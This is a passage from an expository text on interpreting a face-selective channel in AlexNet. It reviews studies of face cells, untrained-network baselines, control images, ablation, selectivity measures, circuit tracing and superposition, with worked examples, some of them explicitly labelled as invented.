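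In *The neural code for “face cells” is not face-specific*, Vinken, Prince and colleagues (2023) recorded how cells in and around face patches (clusters of face cells) responded to hundreds of non-face objects. Each cell responded more to some objects than to others, and from these differences they could predict how face-selective the cell was. Colour and simple shape properties did not account for this. The responses to objects also contained information about a cell's tuning that its responses to faces did not provide.

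On this view, a face cell measures some complicated visual property that faces have a lot of and other objects have to varying degrees. The comparison images should therefore include many kinds of object, and weak and moderate responses are worth studying as closely as strong ones.

Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, argue that this is only half the story. They showed macaques 1,525 faces and 1,392 objects, described each picture by 60 features taken from AlexNet's fc6 layer, and modelled a cell's response $r$ as

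$$r = \mathbf{c}\cdot\mathbf{f}$$

where $\mathbf{f}$ lists the features of the picture and $\mathbf{c}$ is the cell's preferred axis, the direction in which its response rises. If a cell treats faces like any other object, the axis calculated from faces should match the one calculated from objects.

Over the whole response, the two axes were practically unrelated, but they agreed between 50 and 100 milliseconds after the picture appeared. The axis for faces then changed direction, and in 62% of the cells in one face patch it clearly reversed along the two main dimensions. The axis for objects did not change. Shi and colleagues interpret this as a switch from a general code that detects faces to a specialized one that tells them apart. The switch was weaker for illusory faces.

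Channel 151 can't make such a switch, because its filter is fixed and AlexNet processes each picture in a single pass. Shi and colleagues ran the same analysis on AlexNet's units and found that the face and object axes were correlated. The early phase, in which faces and objects share one code, is therefore the better analogy for a convolutional unit. Grace Lindsay, a psychologist and neuroscientist quoted in The Transmitter's *switching neural code may solve ongoing face recognition debate*, says that neuroscience should abandon the idea that a cell has a fixed response to select stimuli. A channel in AlexNet does have a fixed response, which makes it much easier to test.

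### Face units in networks that have learned nothing

Even if a channel passes several of these controls, its response to faces may not come from training. *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* (Baek, Song and colleagues, 2021) reports face-selective units in an untrained AlexNet whose convolutional layers had random weights.

The test images were grey pictures of faces, hands, horns, flowers, chairs and shuffled faces, with 200 of each kind and similar brightness, contrast, size and position across the classes. Each position of every channel counted as a separate unit, so conv5 has 43,264 units. A unit was face-selective if it responded significantly more to faces than to each non-face class, at P < 0.001 with no correction for the number of units tested. Across 100 random networks, conv5 had an average of 250 such units (standard deviation 63), or 0.58% of the layer. The share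 was about 0.5% in conv3 and conv4, and almost zero in the first two layers.

The observed 250 face-selective units are far more than chance would produce, even without a correction for testing so many units. A single comparison at this threshold would give 43 false positives (0.001 × 43,264), of which about 22 would respond more to faces. But a face-selective unit has to respond significantly more to faces than to every non-face class. If the responses to faces and to four other classes all followed the same distribution, a unit would pass all four comparisons less than once in a million times, and chance would produce about 0.04 units per network.

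But the units are not independent. The 169 positions of a channel share one filter, neighbouring positions cover mostly the same pixels, and all channels build on the same earlier layers. This doesn't change the average number of false positives, but it makes the number vary more between networks. One network might have none and another several dozen, so the usual formula for independent tests would badly understate the spread. Baek and colleagues largely avoid the problem by repeating the experiment with 100 sets of random weights. If all the networks were tested on the same 200 faces, a quirk of those photographs could still have affected every network. But the units also preferred faces in four other sets, including 50 photographs held back from the selection and 50 computer-generated faces.

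So the selectivity is real, but the calculation above assumes that a random unit responds equally to all classes, which is unlikely. A random filter's output still depends on the picture, so its average will usually be slightly different for faces than for chairs. With 200 pictures per class, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation is enough to reach P < 0.001. A unit that only just passes would have a best informedness of roughly 0.13 against each class, which makes it a very poor face detector.

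Many of the units did better than that. Baek and colleagues measured selectivity with an index that, unlike the contrast index, takes the spread of the responses into account:

$$\text{FSI} = \frac{\bar R_{\text{face}} - \bar R_{\text{non-face}}}{\sqrt{(\sigma^2_{\text{face}} + \sigma^2_{\text{non-face}})/2}}$$

Here $\bar R$ is the average response and $\sigma$ its standard deviation. In an example network with 465 face units, the index did not differ significantly from that of 158 monkey neurons (P = 0.08), although a test comparing the whole distributions showed a difference (P = 0.0002).

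The same network also had 772 units selective for horns, 107 for flowers, 63 for chairs and 7 for hands. Baek and colleagues tested the 1,000 ImageNet classes and found selective units for 39 of them. Classes whose pictures formed a tight cluster in conv5's responses tended to have more selective units (a correlation of 0.59), and the classes with many units mostly had a simple, consistent layout. A face also has a simple layout, with a few dark areas in fixed places on a lighter oval.

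### Which controls the untrained units pass

The untrained units also did well on several controls in the test plan. They responded more to intact faces than to shuffled ones, and no more to shuffled faces than to other objects. The result was the same for "texforms", distorted pictures that keep the local texture of a face but not its overall form. The units also responded less to upside-down faces. Baek and colleagues conclude that the units are selective for the whole face rather than for its parts.

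The evidence from the shuffled faces may be weaker than it looks, because Baek and colleagues list them among the image classes they used to select the units. If a unit had to prefer faces to shuffled faces to be selected, the later comparison was bound to show the same preference. The comparison with texforms doesn't have this problem.

The synthetic images also looked like faces. One method showed the network 2,500 pictures of light and dark blobs, summed them with each picture weighted by the unit's response, and repeated this 100 times, starting each time from the previous result. This method uses no image generator, so the images' face-like layout could not have come from one. The images also correlated more with real faces than the images for horn, flower, chair or hand units did. A face-like synthetic image for channel 151 therefore does not prove that training produced the pattern.

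Each of these units occupies a single position in a channel, whereas channel 151 is usually described as responding to faces wherever they appear. Baek and colleagues report that no particular filter produces most of the face units. The 250 units average about one per channel across 256 channels, each of which has 169 positions. The test faces were all in roughly the same place, so a unit may respond to whatever normally appears at its position in a centred portrait. Baek and colleagues did find that single units keep their preference when the faces move, turn or change size within a fairly wide range. But a channel that is active wherever a face appears is a stronger finding than a unit that is selective at one position.

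Untrained networks give a baseline for any of the measurements. One can create, say, 20 copies of AlexNet with different random weights, run the same faces and controls through them, and record the best result among the 256 channels of each copy. The best result is the fair comparison because channel 151 was also picked from 256 channels. If channel 151 reaches an informedness of 0.6 and the best random channels reach 0.2, training probably accounts for most of the difference. Le's team made this kind of comparison for their face neuron.

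The baseline affects the explanation that the network *learned* to respond to faces because they help with the labels. It doesn't affect the description of what a unit responds to, since a random unit that prefers faces to every comparison class is face-selective for those classes, whatever the reason.

### What training adds

Baek and colleagues also trained the network on three sets of images. Face selectivity fell after training on 500 ImageNet classes without recognisable faces. More surprisingly, it also fell after training on ordinary ImageNet, which does contain faces. It rose only when they added a class made up of the face images used elsewhere in the study, so part of the rise may come from training on those particular pictures.

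Every kind of training reduced the number of face-selective units. Baek and colleagues suggest that training with faces sharpens the strongly tuned units and eliminates the weakly tuned ones. A classifier that used the face units did detect faces better after the network was trained with the face class than before.

The fall in face selectivity after ordinary ImageNet training undermines the assumption that such training makes units more face-selective in general. Channel 151, which comes from a network trained in this way, could still be an exception. The fall was measured across thousands of single positions tested on centred grey pictures, and a few channels could become much more selective while the typical unit becomes less so.

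Gupta and Dobs (2025), in *Human-like face pareidolia emerges in deep neural networks*, studied which training tasks make a network treat illusory faces the way people do. They trained five copies of VGG16 on different combinations of tasks, using 423 kinds of object and 1,714 people, and tested them on the illusory faces, matched objects and real faces from Wardle's study. For each layer, they calculated how similar the activations were for every pair of pictures and checked whether the illusory faces grouped with the real faces or with the objects.

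Learning to name objects mattered most for grouping illusory faces in objects with real faces. The correlation with a pattern that groups them this way reached 0.31 in the network trained only on objects but never exceeded 0.12 in the network trained only to identify people. The networks that had learned to name objects also matched recordings of human brain activity better, although their correlations peaked at only 0.13 to 0.14.

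Gupta and Dobs then gave each network a new final stage that chooses between "face" and "object", and covered parts of the illusory faces to see which areas supported each answer. For the network trained both to name objects and to identify people, 72% of the pixels in the eye region and 67% of those around the mouth supported "face". For the network trained only on objects, more of the mouth region supported "face" than "object" (64% against 37%), but less of the eye region did (42% against 56%).

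These results describe whole networks, and Gupta and Dobs note that they didn't examine the role of individual units. Still, the network trained only on objects is the one most like AlexNet, and it relied on a different part of the face from the one people mostly use. Someone testing channel 151 should therefore measure its responses to eyes and mouths separately, instead of assuming that the eyes matter most.

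Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024) looked at units in *Face processing emerges from object-trained convolutional neural networks*. They retrained only the last layer of five ImageNet-trained networks to tell faces from objects, and all five did so with over 97% accuracy. The networks classified 13 to 20% of illusory faces as faces, compared with 5 to 7% of ordinary objects. Turning the images upside down lowered accuracy by 5 to 8 percentage points for faces but did not lower it for objects.

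Among the units that feed the last layer, 10 to 20% had activations that correlated with correct answers on faces, 20 to 30% with correct answers on objects, and under 10% with both. The test Zhao and colleagues used is too weak to support their description of the first group as finely tuned to faces. With 300 pictures, a correlation of 0.11 reaches their threshold of P < 0.05 but accounts for little more than 1% of the variation in a unit's activation. About 5% of the units would be expected to reach that threshold by chance alone.

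Zhao and colleagues also assume that the original networks had never seen a human face, because ImageNet's maintainers have blurred the faces. But the standard weights for these networks were probably trained before the faces were blurred. A second experiment avoids this question because they trained the networks from scratch on a smaller collection from which assistants had removed the people and, in one version, the animals too.

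These networks were much worse at the task. Most of them mistook about a third of ordinary objects for faces. When the training pictures contained no people or animals, the networks classified illusory faces as faces only 2 to 11 percentage points more often than ordinary objects, and for two of the five networks the difference was not significant. Including animals made the effect slightly larger on average, though only one network showed a clear change. So general training on objects seems to produce a small sensitivity to face-like arrangements. Channel 151 responds to cats and lions, so repeating the training without animals would test whether a similar channel still appears.

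### Three controls on whole models

The value of controls is easiest to see when a response looks convincing without them. In *Faces in Things, Faces in Nothing*, Chen, Soydaner and Saunders (2026) asked six vision models whether the face in a picture was human, animal, cartoon, alien or other. They tested the models' answers, not single units. The pictures came from Hamilton's collection of illusory faces, and the main comparison used 400 that people had judged to look like something other than a human face.

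For each one they made three controls from the same photograph: a piece of the background, the face region cut into 8 by 8 tiles and shuffled, and a plain patch in the region's average colour. The table shows the percentage of times each model answered "human".

| Model | Face-like region | Background | Shuffled tiles | Plain colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 59.0 | 12.2 | 25.0 | 0.0 |
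| Qwen2-VL | 51.2 | 51.5 | 59.0 | 100 |
| SmolVLM | 4.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| CLIP, smaller version | 18.8 | 28.2 | 86.0 | 31.0 |
| CLIP, larger version | 43.8 | 50.5 | 86.8 | 86.8 |
| ViT-B/16 | 5.0 | 9.0 | 8.5 | 0.5 |

LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2-VL and SmolVLM answer in words, CLIP picks the description that best matches the picture, and ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer that compares the picture with labelled examples. LLaVA-1.5 answered "human" much less often once the face-like arrangement was gone, whereas Qwen2-VL gave that answer for every plain patch. The first column alone doesn't show this difference, because the two models' results there are nearly the same. Qwen2-VL also reported a person in every one of the 20 plain patches it was asked to describe, and it answered "human" when given the question without a picture.

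SmolVLM rarely answered "human", but when it did, it was almost always for a face-like region, much like a selective unit with poor recall.

Chen and colleagues subtract the rate for each control from the rate for the face-like regions:

$$\Delta_c = p_{\text{region}} - p_{\text{control}}$$

For LLaVA-1.5, this gives differences of 47 points against the background, 34 against shuffled tiles and 59 against plain colour. The same subtraction works for channel 151 if $p$ is the share of pictures that exceed its threshold. Reporting all three differences is better than averaging them, because each control removes something different. For the smaller version of CLIP, the average would hide that shuffling raised the rate by 67 points.

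CLIP's preference for shuffled pictures didn't depend on the seams between the tiles, since Chen and colleagues got similar results with strongly blurred pictures and with another form of scrambling that has no tiles. However, the preference depended on which descriptions CLIP could choose from. When they gave CLIP several descriptions per category, including concrete ones for "other" such as a texture that is not a face, both versions classified the face-like regions as "human" more often than they did any control.

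The wording of the question affected LLaVA-1.5 just as much. When the question gave only the category names, the model called 11% of the face-like regions and 12% of the plain patches human. When the question also mentioned that the picture might contain a face-like pattern, and widened "human" to include such patterns, it called 96% of the face-like regions and 100% of the plain patches human. The choice of comparison images similarly affects what we conclude about a single channel.

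## Testing whether the network uses the unit as information about faces

Control images can show which property of a face drives channel 151, but not what the later layers do with its activation. Measuring recall and precision on labelled images shows whether the activation carries information about faces. Whether the later layers use that information, and whether training produced the channel because the information is useful, are separate questions that these measurements don't answer.

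Even a channel that separates faces well has no effect on the output if the later layers don't use it. More likely, the network uses the channel for some pictures and not for others. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square over a photograph of people and a dog. The most active map in the fifth layer picked out the faces, but the classification depended on the dog. Anyone who had looked only at that map would have thought that faces were driving the decision. The correct answer was a dog, so the example doesn't show that the face map is useless for recognising other things, such as a wedding.

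### What the explanation for channel 151 predicts

If faces are useful partial information for the later classification, as Yosinski and colleagues propose, then switching the channel off should lower accuracy more for classes whose pictures usually contain people than for other classes. The labels from Yang and colleagues show which classes those are. Faces appear in more than 90% of the images for volleyball and military uniform, 48% for musical instruments and 35% for wheeled vehicles, but only 1.8% for insects and 0.1% for the rock beauty, a saltwater fish.

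Channel 151 also responds to cats and lions, so if the network uses it for faces of any kind, accuracy on the cat classes should fall too. The share of pictures with a face is only a rough guide to how much a face helps the network classify them, since a driver's face behind a windscreen adds little when the vehicle's wheels are visible.

A channel that responds to bare skin would produce a similar pattern of damage, because pictures that show faces also show skin. Classes such as sandals, whose pictures often show feet but no face, can help distinguish a skin channel from a face channel.

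### Switching a channel off

Ablation means switching a unit off and measuring what changes in the output. For channel 151 it works like this:

1. Run labelled images that were not used in training through the network, and record the accuracy for each class.
2. Run the same images again, setting all 169 cells of the channel's map to zero before the next layer receives them. Leave everything else as it is.
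3. Subtract the new accuracy from the old one, class by class.
4. Do the same for other conv5 channels, one at a time, to see how much damage removing any channel does.

After conv5, a pooling step reduces each map to 6 by 6 values, and every unit in fc6 has its own weight for each of them. Removing channel 151 therefore changes the total $z_j$ of fc6 unit $j$ by

$$\Delta z_j = -\sum_{p=1}^{36} w_{jp}\,a_p$$

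where $a_p$ is the channel's pooled activation at position $p$ and $w_{jp}$ is the weight on it. If the channel is silent on a picture, nothing changes. So any accuracy lost by zeroing comes from pictures on which the channel was active.

The main alternative to setting a channel to zero is setting it to its average activation. Suppose a channel is at 10 on a fifth of all pictures and at 0 on the rest, so its average is 2. Zeroing lowers the activation by 10 on that fifth and doesn't change it on the rest. Using the average lowers it by 8 on that fifth and raises it by 2 on the rest, as if those pictures contained a trace of a face. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) compared the two methods on convolutional networks in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*. They found that using the average did significantly more damage, and they used zero from then on. The added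 activation might explain their result, though they didn't test that. For a face channel it makes sense to report both results, because damage to the bird classes that appears only with the average probably comes from the replacement value.

A small drop in accuracy doesn't show that the channel is unimportant. Removing it doesn't change the other conv5 channels, since nothing in AlexNet feeds back to them, but they may already carry the same information. Suppose the correct class leads the runner-up by 3 points, and two face channels each contribute 2 points to that lead. Removing either one leaves a lead of 1, so the classification stays correct and both channels look dispensable. Removing both puts the correct class 1 point behind. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) warn in *Selectivity considered harmful* that this kind of redundancy can lead to the false conclusion that a property hardly matters.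 Researchers can address this by measuring the change in the lead as well as the accuracy, and by removing similar channels together.

The comparison in step 4 matters because removing any channel disturbs the network a little. AlexNet is small enough that all 255 other channels in the layer can be tested. If that is too much work, a random sample should be drawn from channels whose average activation is similar to the face unit's, because removing a channel that barely activates will have little effect.

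### Reading the losses class by class

The accuracies in this table are invented. The shares of images with a face come from Yang's labels, except the share for cats, which is also invented.

| Classes | Images with a face | Full network | Face channel removed | Random channel removed (average of 50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | 59% | 50.0% | 46.0% | 49.7% |
| Musical instruments | 48% | 60.0% | 57.5% | 59.8% |
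| Wheeled vehicles | 35% | 65.0% | 64.6% | 64.7% |
| Cats, large and small | 5% | 62.0% | 57.0% | 61.6% |
| Birds | 2% | 70.0% | 69.9% | 69.8% |
| All 1,000 classes | 17% | 57.0% | 56.6% | 56.8% |

The difference between the last two columns is the extra loss from removing the face channel rather than a random one. It is 3.7 points for the clothing classes, 2.3 for musical instruments, and practically zero for vehicles and birds, which is roughly what the explanation predicts. Cats lose an extra 4.6 points, so the network evidently doesn't use this channel for human faces alone. The extra loss in the bottom row is only 0.2 points, so anyone who looked only at that row would conclude that the channel hardly matters.

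Researchers should choose the groups before looking at the results. ImageNet's validation set has 50 images per class, so each image counts for 2 percentage points of its class's accuracy. With 1,000 classes, some class will probably lose several points whichever channel is removed, and it is easy to think of a reason afterwards. The 49 clothing classes together have 2,450 images, so their average is much more stable.

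One can then split the clothing images into those with a face and those without. If accuracy falls only on the images with a face, the loss has to do with people. If it falls just as much on images without one, such as a jacket on a hanger, the channel is contributing other information, perhaps about folds or collars.

One can also run the experiment in reverse by copying the channel's activations from a portrait into the network's run on a picture of a jacket on a hanger. If the probabilities of classes whose images often include people rise, activity in this channel is enough to shift the network's decision towards those classes.

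### Do selective units matter?

The published evidence on whether networks need their selective units looks contradictory. Morcos and colleagues removed units from a small network for handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10 (tiny photographs in ten classes) and a 50-layer ResNet for ImageNet. They measured each unit's selectivity with the contrast index, using the class that activated it most on average, and its importance by how much removing it raised the error over all test images.

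A unit's selectivity did not reliably indicate its importance. The correlation was 0.095 for the digits and −0.428 for CIFAR-10, so the more selective channels in the CIFAR-10 networks tended to be less important. Nearly all of that negative correlation came from the early layers, and there was no relationship in the later layers. Morcos and colleagues conclude that interpreting networks through highly selective units, or through the images that excite them most, "may be misleading".

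Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, repeated this kind of experiment and measured accuracy for each class separately. In one of their networks, an AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of place, removing a conv5 channel that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points for youth hostels and by 15 for bedrooms. Removing a channel that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy for the waterfall class by 50 points. For more than half of the conv5 channels, removing that channel alone caused a loss of over 10 points in at least one class, while the overall loss always stayed below 1 point.

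These numbers are compatible because the overall accuracy averages over so many classes. A loss of 23 points in one class out of 365 lowers the average by only 0.06 points. With 200 test images per class, the bed channel's overall loss corresponds to about 146 images, and youth hostels and bedrooms account for 76 of them. (The published accuracies are rounded, so the total could be anywhere from about 70 to 220.)

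The largest loss among 365 classes will look impressive for almost any unit, because it is the worst case. Zhou and colleagues controlled for this well. They rotated the layer's activations into random mixtures of channels, removed one mixture at a time and rotated the rest back. The worst-hit class lost less than when they removed a real channel, so the concentrated damage isn't just a result of removing something from the layer.

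They also tested whether knowing what a unit responds to helps to predict which class it matters for most. They trained a simple classifier to make this prediction on the conv5 channels of three copies of the network, then tested it on the channels of two other copies. Using only the scores from Network Dissection, it was right 38.7% of the time, compared with about 0.3% for a random guess among 365 classes. This result strongly supports the general practice of interpreting units, although most of the predictions were wrong.

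The two studies agree on overall accuracy. Zhou and colleagues also found that removing a more selective unit tends to lower overall accuracy less, but lowers accuracy on the worst-hit class more. Removing a unit that matters for many classes can lower average accuracy considerably, even if the unit isn't selective for any of them. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) similarly reports that some units mattered for most classes, some for particular classes and some not at all.

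For channel 151, the class-by-class results are more relevant, because the explanation concerns particular classes. The nearest parallel in the study is an ImageNet channel that responds to wheels, which are part of many objects but not a class themselves. Removing it most impaired recognition of classes in which wheels are important. Another channel responds to trade signs on a white background, and removing it impaired recognition of ambulances, tow trucks and pop bottles. So a channel can matter for classes that share the pattern it responds to but have little else in common, much as a face channel might matter for both volleyball and bridegrooms.

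Morcos and colleagues note that they measured selectivity only for classes, not for features. The two can be hard to tell apart with their index. A perfect face detector would score about 0.70 for "bridegroom" because nearly all bridegroom pictures contain a face, so it would count as highly class-selective.

Gale and colleagues suggest that researchers in this field disagree partly because they use different measures of selectivity. Their criticism of the contrast index may also help explain the weak correlations, because removing a unit whose high score comes from a few strong responses can't change the overall error much.

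The type of network also affects the results. Both studies found that batch normalisation, which rescales a channel's activations during training, makes networks less dependent on single channels. Zhou and colleagues found that randomly switching off half of conv5's channels during training had the same effect. AlexNet uses neither technique in its convolutional layers, so it is one of the networks more likely to have a channel whose removal does visible damage.

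### Training a network to do without

Ablation shows what happens when a finished network loses a channel, but not whether the network needed to learn such a channel at all. Leavitt and Morcos tried to answer the second question by changing selectivity during training. They added a term to the loss, the quantity that training reduces:

$$\text{loss} = \text{classification error} - \alpha\,\mu_{SI}$$

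Here $\mu_{SI}$ is the average selectivity index of the convolutional channels. A negative $\alpha$ penalises selectivity, and a positive one rewards it.

Penalising selectivity did little harm to accuracy. In a ResNet18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, the average selectivity index fell from 0.35 to 0.22 while accuracy rose from 51.6% to 53.6%. Even with the index down to 0.12, accuracy was about the same as in the ordinary network. A ResNet20 trained on CIFAR-10 lost only about 2 points when its selectivity was close to zero. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy at every strength tested.

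A network could avoid the penalty by spreading the same information over several channels, so Leavitt and Morcos also searched each layer for the mixture of channels with the highest selectivity. In general, the penalty lowered this maximum too, which suggests that the information had not simply spread to other channels. In the last two convolutional layers, however, the maximum was nearly the same regardless of the penalty, which is consistent with the information having spread out. Channel 151 is in the last convolutional layer of its network, so this exception may apply to it.

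An ordinary network may still depend heavily on its selective channels, even though a network trained under the penalty has found another solution. The two kinds of experiment can therefore give conflicting results about a channel without either being wrong.

The same reasoning applies to the face-blurring experiments by Yang and colleagues. Blurring faces lowered top-5 accuracy by 0.1 to 0.7 points depending on the network, and by 0.4 points on average. Top-5 accuracy counts a picture as correct if the right class is among the network's five best guesses. Covering the faces with a grey box lowered it by 0.7 points on average. These figures are averages over 1,000 classes, so if the whole 0.4-point drop came from the 106 classes in which most pictures contain a face, accuracy on those classes would have fallen by nearly 4 points on average.

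The experiment removes less information than it seems to. Yang and colleagues put the grey box where the face had been, so a network trained on such pictures can learn that a grey box means a person. A blurred face is still an oval of skin with hair around it. The network loses the details of the face but can still detect that one is there, and that may be all it needs from the face to recognise a military uniform.

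Yang and colleagues also retrained their networks for other tasks, including classifying attributes of faces. Networks first trained on pictures with hidden faces did about as well on that task as the others, even though they had seen no clear faces before it. Further training on face pictures can apparently make up for the lack of earlier exposure. Small losses after retraining therefore don't rule out that an ordinary network relies heavily on its face channels.

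Covering faces without retraining would be a better test for channel 151, especially combined with ablation. Suppose covering the faces lowers accuracy on the clothing classes from 50% to 44% in the intact network, but only from 46% to 44% when channel 151 is off. Turning the channel off shrinks the effect of covering the faces from 6 points to 2, so about two thirds of that effect depended on the channel. Covering an equally large patch of background in the same pictures would show how much of the loss comes from covering anything at all.

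### Removing all the face-selective units

Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024), in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, tested a prediction close to the one for channel 151, but on many units at once. They trained an AlexNet on ImageNet's pictures without the labels. They trained it to produce similar outputs for altered versions of the same picture, while keeping the numbers in its output as independent of one another as possible. They looked for units that responded significantly more to faces than to the other kinds of picture they showed, and did the same for bodies, scenes and written words.

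To measure recognition, they trained a final stage to sort images into the 1,000 classes, with a penalty that pushed most of its weights towards zero. The intact network reached an average top-5 accuracy of 61.5%. They then set all the face-selective units in every layer to zero, recorded the change in accuracy for each class, and repeated this for the body, scene and word units.

This gives four lists of 1,000 losses. The correlation was −0.21 between faces and scenes, −0.08 between faces and words, and 0.02 on average over all pairs. If the selective units were interchangeable, the lists should correlate strongly, because removing any group would harm the same classes. Removing the face units therefore harms different classes than removing the scene units does. The other three groups are a better control for general damage than random units because they are also selective.

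The remaining step is to correlate the 1,000 losses from the face lesion with the share of pictures in each class that contain a face, using Yang's labels. A strong relationship would support the prediction for face-selective units as a group. It wouldn't show whether the prediction holds for channel 151, because removing hundreds of units can do damage that removing any one of them would not.

The study also shows that face-selective units can arise without helping to predict labels, since this network developed them without ever seeing a label. They may still arise because faces help to tell pictures apart, whether or not the pictures have labels. Training clearly mattered, because only 14.6% of the fc6 units in an untrained AlexNet were selective for one of the four kinds of picture, against 35.7% after training, and the untrained units' preferences didn't carry over to a second set of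 pictures. Baek's team, by contrast, found that their untrained face units kept their preference on new pictures. Different test pictures and criteria may explain the disagreement, but it's still unclear how much face preference to expect before training.

*Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks* (Dobs et al., 2022) describes a network trained both to identify people and to name objects. The network developed a separate set of face filters, and removing them selectively impaired face recognition. This is good evidence that a network can rely on specialised face filters. But this network was explicitly trained to recognise faces, so the result provides little evidence about networks trained only to name objects.

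A follow-up on the same kind of network shows why measuring selectivity can't replace ablation. In *Selective Is Selective, or Not?*, Lado and Dobs (2025) ranked filters by four common measures of face selectivity and compared these rankings with how much damage removing each filter did. Even the best measure had an absolute rank correlation of only 0.29 with the damage, which leaves more than 90% of the variation in ranks unexplained.

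Lado and Dobs then took 96 filters chosen by each measure and trained a simple classifier to identify people from the filters' activations. All four sets did about equally well, so they contained similar amounts of information about faces, but that information was a poor guide to how much the network depended on each filter. Their study is short and covers a network trained to recognise faces, so the numbers may differ for AlexNet. Still, their results make it risky to infer a filter's importance from its selectivity score.

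### Reading the weights

Ablation shows that a channel matters for certain classes. The weights can show how, because they determine which earlier patterns excite the channel and which later units it excites or inhibits.

In the original AlexNet, each conv5 filter has 1,728 incoming weights, one for each of 3 by 3 positions in 192 conv4 channels. If channel 151's largest positive weights came from eye channels in the upper part of the filter and mouth channels in the lower part, they would support the label "face" much better than large weights from channels for skin-coloured patches. A large weight has little effect if its input is nearly always zero, so it helps to multiply each weight by the typical activation of its input. The names of the conv4 channels are also interpretations and need the same checks as the name of channel 151.

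The outgoing side is harder to read. Channel 151 has 36 pooled values and fc6 has 4,096 units, which makes 147,456 weights, and two more layers follow before the output. A gradient can summarise this whole path. For class $k$ with score $s_k$, the channel's contribution on one picture is approximately

$$C_k \approx \sum_u a_u\,\frac{\partial s_k}{\partial a_u}$$

where $u$ runs over the cells of the map. This estimates how far the score would fall if one set the channel to zero, for all classes after a single forward run. It is accurate only if the score changes in proportion to the activation, so it is a good way to choose which classes to examine and a poor replacement for the ablation itself.

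*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) traces weights through several layers of Inception V1 and describes a circuit that recognises dog heads. One pathway responds to heads facing left and the other to heads facing right. Each inhibits the other, and a later unit receives positive weights from both, so it responds to heads facing either way. This claim is much more specific than "this unit responds to dog heads", because it predicts that if somebody removes one pathway, the later unit should stop responding to heads facing one way and continue responding to heads facing the other.

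*Curve Detectors* (Cammarata et al., 2020) gives the most thorough defence of the claim that single units have a meaning. It studies units in the same network that respond to curved lines at particular angles. Synthetic images made to activate these units showed curves, as did the dataset photographs that activated them strongly. When the researchers rotated artificial curves, the response of one unit faded as that of the unit tuned to the next angle rose. The incoming weights combined shorter lines into curves, and later units used the curve detectors to build circles and other rounded shapes. The researchers also set the weights by hand, following their own account of how the units work, and the resulting units behaved much like the learned ones.

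Each kind of evidence makes up for a weakness in another. Drawn curves contain no fur or skin to explain the response, the incoming weights show why the unit responds, and the outgoing weights show that later layers use it. If channel 151 passed similar tests, it would be reasonable to say that the network uses it as information about faces. But faces are harder to test than curves, because a program can draw a curve at every angle and radius, while no short formula produces every face and nothing else. A test of a face channel will therefore always depend more on which pictures somebody chose.

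## Naming the unit: mixed responses, other units of analysis and automated labels

Even after measuring what a unit responds to and how the network uses it, researchers may need more than one name for it. A channel can respond to faces and also to something unrelated to them. A unit is polysemantic if it responds to several things with no evident common property.

### Cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars

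*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) reports, for example, that unit 4e:55, channel 55 in layer mixed4e of Inception V1, responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars.

The pictures may share a property that nobody has named. A cat's face has two round, shiny eyes with a nose between them, and the front of a car has two round, shiny headlights with a grille between them, so a channel that responds to pairs of bright discs would be active for both. Alternatively, the channel may represent several unrelated features.

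Olah and colleagues argue that the features are unrelated. Their synthetic images show the eyes and whiskers of a cat, furry legs and shiny car fronts, "not some subtle shared feature". This is a reasonable argument, because optimising an image for two bright discs would be unlikely to produce whiskers, and cat legs have no discs at all. But it relies heavily on synthetic images. *Feature Visualization* had described the same channel in 2017 using the technique that rewards differences between the images, which can add unrelated details. It listed cats, foxes and cars, but not legs.

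Control images would test the idea of a shared property more directly. One could cover the headlights in photographs of cars and the eyes in photographs of cats, and present two bright discs on a plain background. If the discs alone don't activate the channel and a car without headlights does, the channel isn't a disc detector. That rules out only one shared property, and others remain possible. The incoming weights are more useful. If cats and cars excite 4e:55 through different channels of the previous layer, a common property becomes much less likely. *PURE* (Dreyer, 2024) uses this kind of information to split a polysemantic unit into purer features, according to the circuits that feed it.

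Varied responses don't always make a unit polysemantic. The dog-head unit in Inception V1 responds to heads facing left and heads facing right, which are different patterns of the same thing. Channel 151 responds to human faces, a cat and lions, which also share an obvious description, so nothing published suggests that it is polysemantic. Channel 2, which responds to dog faces and flowers, is a better candidate.

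### Three features in two units

In the preceding layer of the same network, Olah and colleagues found a clue to why training would produce such a unit. That layer, mixed4c, has a channel that responds to cars, with positive weights for windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. The next layer has no such channel, and the information about cars is spread over several channels that mainly respond to dogs. Because the network had already separated cars from dogs in mixed4c, the mixing can't be due to a failure to distinguish them.

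They call this superposition: a layer stores more features than it has units by giving each feature its own combination of units. They believe it saves units for more important tasks. A small invented example shows how it can work. Two units with activations $u_1$ and $u_2$ have to carry three features, and a face produces the activations (10, 0), the front of a car (0, 10) and a flower (8, 8). The next layer recovers the features with three weighted sums, replacing negative totals with zero as usual:

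$$\text{face} = \max(0,\,u_1-u_2),\quad \text{car} = \max(0,\,u_2-u_1),\quad \text{flower} = \max(0,\,u_1+u_2-10)$$

| Picture shows | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | Face | Car | Flower |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A face | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| The front of a car | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| A flower | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| A face and the front of a car | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The first three rows are correct, although neither unit has a single meaning. The last row is wrong because a driver leaning on the bonnet of a car produces a strong signal for "flower" and none for "face". Superposition therefore works best for features that rarely appear together, such as cars and dogs in ImageNet.

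Somebody who studied unit 1 alone could easily conclude that it responds only to faces, because it responds most strongly to them and its top images would mostly show them. Switching it off would remove the face signal, but it would also make a flower produce (0, 8), which the next layer classifies as a car.

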